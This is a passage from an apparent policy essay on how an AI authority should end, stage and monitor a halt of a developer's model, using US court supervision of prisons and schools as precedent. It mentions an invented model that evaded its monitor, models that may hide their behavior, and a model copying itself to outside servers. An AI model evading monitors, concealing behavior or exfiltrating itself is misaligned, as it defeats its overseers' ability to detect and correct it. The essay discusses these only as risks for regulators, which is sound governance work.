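In the second row, the authority leaves even though a 5% chance of a $50 billion loss remains, because staying another month would cost more than the benefit it would bring. In the third row, the authority stays, although the probabilities are the same.

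If a relapse would cause a $50 billion loss, another month is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of relapse by more than two percentage points. If the loss would be $5 trillion, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points would be enough, and nobody can measure a change that small in how a model will behave. An official who fears a catastrophe can therefore nearly always justify another month, and the developer can just as often reply that the improvement is imaginary. For the largest risks, the rule shows why a long halt may be right but is almost useless for deciding when to end it. A legislature would do better to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance, as nuclear regulators do, and accept that officials will be able to estimate the actual risk only roughly.

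The rule can also end a halt too early. If a repair takes three months and does nothing until it is finished, the first month does not reduce the risk, so the authority would leave at once. It should compare the benefit of the whole repair with the cost of all three months. If the finished repair would cut the probability of relapse by eight percentage points, it would be worth $4 billion, and the three-month halt would cost $3 billion.

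The problem is harder if the risk stops falling. Suppose the probability of relapse is stuck at 5% and the possible loss is $5 trillion. Another month would not reduce the risk, so under the rule the authority should leave and accept an expected loss of $250 billion, enough to pay for almost 21 years of the halt. The authority should instead ask whether this model should ever run again, and perhaps let the developer start again from a much earlier checkpoint.

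The developer loses from the delay, so it will tend to find the risk low. Officials would be blamed for a relapse but don't lose from the delay, so they will tend to find the risk high. This is another reason to have someone else estimate the probability.

### How American courts end their supervision

American judges have supervised prisons and schools for decades at a time, and both Congress and the Supreme Court have tried to end that supervision sooner. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 requires any order about prison conditions to go no further than necessary to correct a violation of a federal right, and to do so by the least intrusive means.

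A final order under the act has no set expiry date. Prison officials may ask the court to end it two years after it is issued, and if the court refuses, they may ask again a year later. To keep the order, the judge must find in writing that it is still narrow enough and still needed to correct a "current and ongoing" violation. If the judge has not ruled within 30 days of the request, the order is suspended until the judge rules. The judge can extend the 30 days to 90 for good cause.

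This combines a date with a finding. An AI law could copy the idea with a much shorter period, perhaps two months. But Congress didn't say who must prove whether the violation continues, and federal appeals courts disagree. The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, requires prisoners to prove that it continues, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, requires officials to prove that it has stopped. An AI law should say which side has the burden of proof, because that side will often lose when a model may be hiding its behavior.

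The "current and ongoing" test has the same weakness as California's "imminent danger" test. A prison that provides decent medical care only because a judge is watching has no current violation.

In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), families in Nogales, Arizona, had sued because the state was not doing enough for children learning English. The lower courts had focused on whether Arizona had increased its funding for these pupils. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court told them to ask whether the state was now obeying federal law by any route, such as better teaching methods or management. It said that court supervision should end once a state has a lasting remedy. The dissenters thought the lower courts had already considered these changes, and feared that the decision would make it harder to enforce the rights of pupils like these.

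An AI authority could apply the same principle when a developer solves the problem in an unexpected way. Suppose it has ordered the invented company to rebuild its monitor, but the company instead discards the model, deletes the training tasks that rewarded evasion and starts again with a simpler design. Rebuilding the old monitor may no longer matter. The authority should ask whether the danger is gone and likely to stay gone, and the developer should have to show that it is, as Arizona did.

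### Leaving in stages

An outside authority can withdraw in stages. In 2006, a federal judge put health care in California's prisons under a receiver, a court-appointed manager, after finding that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days on average. The receiver began returning control of medical care to the state in 2015, one prison at a time, starting with Folsom, and in 2024 still had not returned it at some prisons. The state's inspector general examines a prison's medical care before the receiver decides whether to hand it back, and the receiver can resume control if care deteriorates.

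Courts can also end their supervision one subject at a time. In *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), a school desegregation case from Georgia, the Supreme Court let a judge stop supervising how a district assigned its pupils while continuing to supervise other matters, such as how it assigned teachers.

In the invented case, the authority could first let researchers study the stopped model on isolated computers. It could then allow training to resume from a checkpoint that predates the evasion, later let a few employees use the resulting model, and finally permit a public release. Each stage would produce evidence for deciding whether to allow the next. In June, Commerce similarly let trusted partners have Mythos 5 before it released Fable 5, but it gave no test for moving from the first step to the second.

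Withdrawing in stages works less well for AI than for prisons. Folsom's clinic cannot damage another prison's clinic, but employees who use an unsafe model to write code may spread its faults through the whole company. The early stages would therefore need strict limits on where the model's work could be used.

ARI proposes a gradual handover of inspections rather than of a halted project. At first, the government would examine every large developer itself. Once officials certified that private verifiers could handle a subject, such as cyberattacks, each developer would face two examinations on it, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer chose. In the last phase, a second verifier chosen by the government would take over most of the government's examinations.

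The government would never withdraw completely. It would keep doing some of the examinations in every subject, both to check the verifiers' work and to keep its own staff competent. An authority that dismisses all its engineers when a halt ends will have trouble intervening again. The government alone would also judge whether a developer's safety rules were adequate.

### Monitoring and re-entry

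After it leaves, the authority needs a way to find out if the problem returns. An arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, could serve as a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data. These terms are much better than those for the November report, but Anthropic granted them voluntarily. An authority should make similar access a binding condition of its withdrawal.

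Good monitoring also lets the authority leave earlier. If inspectors could catch four out of five relapses before they did any harm, the expected loss from a relapse would drop from $50 billion to $10 billion. The fall from 10% to 6% would then be worth $0.4 billion, less than the month's cost, so the authority could leave. This works only if inspectors catch the relapse in time, because going back to the developer would not help once a model had copied itself to servers around the world.

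The grounds for the authority's return should be written down before it leaves. ARI would allow a special examination after an incident report, a whistleblower's complaint or a significant difference between two examiners' findings. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and within four business days of any major change. If an examiner found an imminent risk of severe harm that the existing rules didn't cover, the government could use its emergency power again.

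For the invented developer, the exit order could restore the halt automatically if the model defeats the new monitor, the company switches the monitor off, or inspectors learn that the company withheld evidence. The authority would not have to prove its whole case again, but the developer could ask for a hearing within days. Automatic penalties can discourage people from reporting faults, though. ARI would protect developers from being punished solely for a truthful disclosure. An exit order could likewise impose a shorter, narrower halt if the company reported the problem itself.

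ARI would also make its whole system expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review each part before then. The expiry date addresses the fear that emergency powers become permanent, but it does not limit how long any particular halt can last.

However, Congress could let the system lapse simply by failing to agree, no matter how dangerous models were by then. The law should also specify what happens to any halt still in force on the last day, for example by extending existing orders for six months while a court decides whether each is still necessary.
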